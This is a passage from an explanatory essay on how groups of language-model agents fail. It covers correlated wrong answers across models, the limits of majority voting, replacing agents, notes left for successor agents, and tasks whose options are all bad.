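Clearer roles and better organisation alone did not fix these problems. Cemri and colleagues also doubted that better models would be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if the structure is flawed. This is close to Hutchins's claim that the same people perform differently when organised differently.

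The newer study *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies what goes wrong when agents discuss a problem over several rounds. Like accident reports, it covers only failures, so it can't show whether the same problems also occur in discussions that end in a right answer. If agents often ignored another agent's objection before giving a wrong answer, for instance, they may have done so just as often before giving a right one.

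### Programs that make the same mistake

A group of agents can detect an error when its members disagree. *The Six Sigma Agent* describes a system that uses this by giving several agents the same work and taking the answer they agree on. If 15 agents are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right 99.6 percent of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the vote adds little. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had this problem because it compared two position estimates that drifted together.

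*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models make the same mistake with a simple ratio:

correlated wrong-answer agreement = answers where both are wrong in the same way ÷ answers where at least one is wrong

Suppose two programs each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on 10, and on 8 of those they give the same wrong answer. At least one program is wrong on 30 questions, so the ratio of shared wrong answers to questions either program got wrong is 8 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.27. Someone who uses the second program to check the first will see them disagree on 12 of the first program's 20 mistakes and will miss the other 8. If the mistakes were independent and each question had three equally likely wrong options, both programs would be wrong on the same question only about 4 times, and would give the same wrong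 answer on about one of those.

Real models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models from Meta chose the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9 percent, although nobody has publicly described a connection between them. These are older models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. But more accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes, so newer models might be even less useful as checks on each other.

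*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both usually gave it with high confidence. The sample was small, and at least some of the overlap in wrong answers could have been due to chance.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results from a benchmark of legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

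The benchmark counts the collective as one that "knows" the answer if at least one of the 15 models is right, which happened on 98.4 percent of the questions. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 programs guessing at random among four options would include a correct answer about 98.7 percent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Even if one model did know, nobody could tell from the votes which one to believe. In the hidden-profile tasks, by contrast, an agent could state the missing fact and the others could use it.

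A group of programs can still detect errors using software tests, a calculator or a second sensor, which don't necessarily share a language model's misconceptions. Adding one of these would probably improve error detection more than adding a sixteenth model.

### Losing a member and starting a new one

None of the hidden-profile experiments tested whether a group could recover from losing an agent. If Agent 2 crashed before the evacuation discussion, the other three could not find out about the dam, however well they reasoned. Giving each fact to two agents would fix this, and would also make it more likely that somebody mentions the fact.

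Jen-tse Huang and colleagues came closer to a test in 2025 by putting faulty agents into groups. The groups that lost the least accuracy had one agent in charge of two others that also talked to each other. That supports a clear chain of command, although the researchers used older models and designed the kinds of mistakes the faulty agents made. Nobody appears to have repeated the gyrocompass failure with language models by taking away an instrument mid-task and seeing whether the agents find a new way to divide the work.

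A company can replace a trained agent with another copy in seconds, but the copy makes the same mistakes as the original. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but it can also change how the group works together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) therefore recommends testing any agent again after an update. People at the AI company do most of the work of renewing such a group, because they train the next model.

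Agents can also leave written notes for their successors. Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst studied a simple form of this in 1991, using neural networks that learned how the phases of the moon relate to the tides and made external structures that later generations learned from. According to the summary on UCSD's page *Computational demonstrations of cognitive processes that transcend the boundaries of individual agents*, later generations gained abilities that no network could have acquired in its own lifetime. Written memory can therefore renew a group's abilities, at least in a very simple world.

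Hutchins and Hazlehurst's networks changed as they learned, but a language model normally stays the same after reading a note, so an agent built on one has to read the note again next time. If the note is good, a new agent may do the job as well as the old one did, which is enough for renewal in a narrow sense. The result is less clear if the note is wrong, because a successor built on the same model may find the mistake as plausible as the agent that wrote it did. Researchers could test this by planting an error in the notes, passing them through ten successive agents that each do the task and rewrite the notes, and checking whether any of them removes the error.

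### Who notices that the task is wrong

People chose the tasks in all of these experiments with language models, and decided or approved what counted as a correct answer. Magnus argued that without a task, nobody can say that a system has made a mistake. But people can also choose the wrong task. In the evacuation example, the agents had to choose one of three places. If the safest plan had been for everyone to stay at home, even a group that shared every fact would have given a bad answer, and that answer would have been marked correct.

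Questioning a task seems to require different abilities from sharing facts. An agent has to notice that something outside the instructions matters, and the rest of the group has to take it seriously instead of returning to the three options. The HiddenBench results don't show whether language models can do this, because rejecting all the options would have counted as a failure.

Researchers could fairly easily add tasks in which every option is bad, tell the agents that they may say so, and count how often they do. The test should also include tasks with a good option, because a group that objects to everything isn't useful either. People would still have to write the first set of these tasks and decide which options were bad. In a real evacuation, someone with the authority to change the plan would also have to be listening to the agents.
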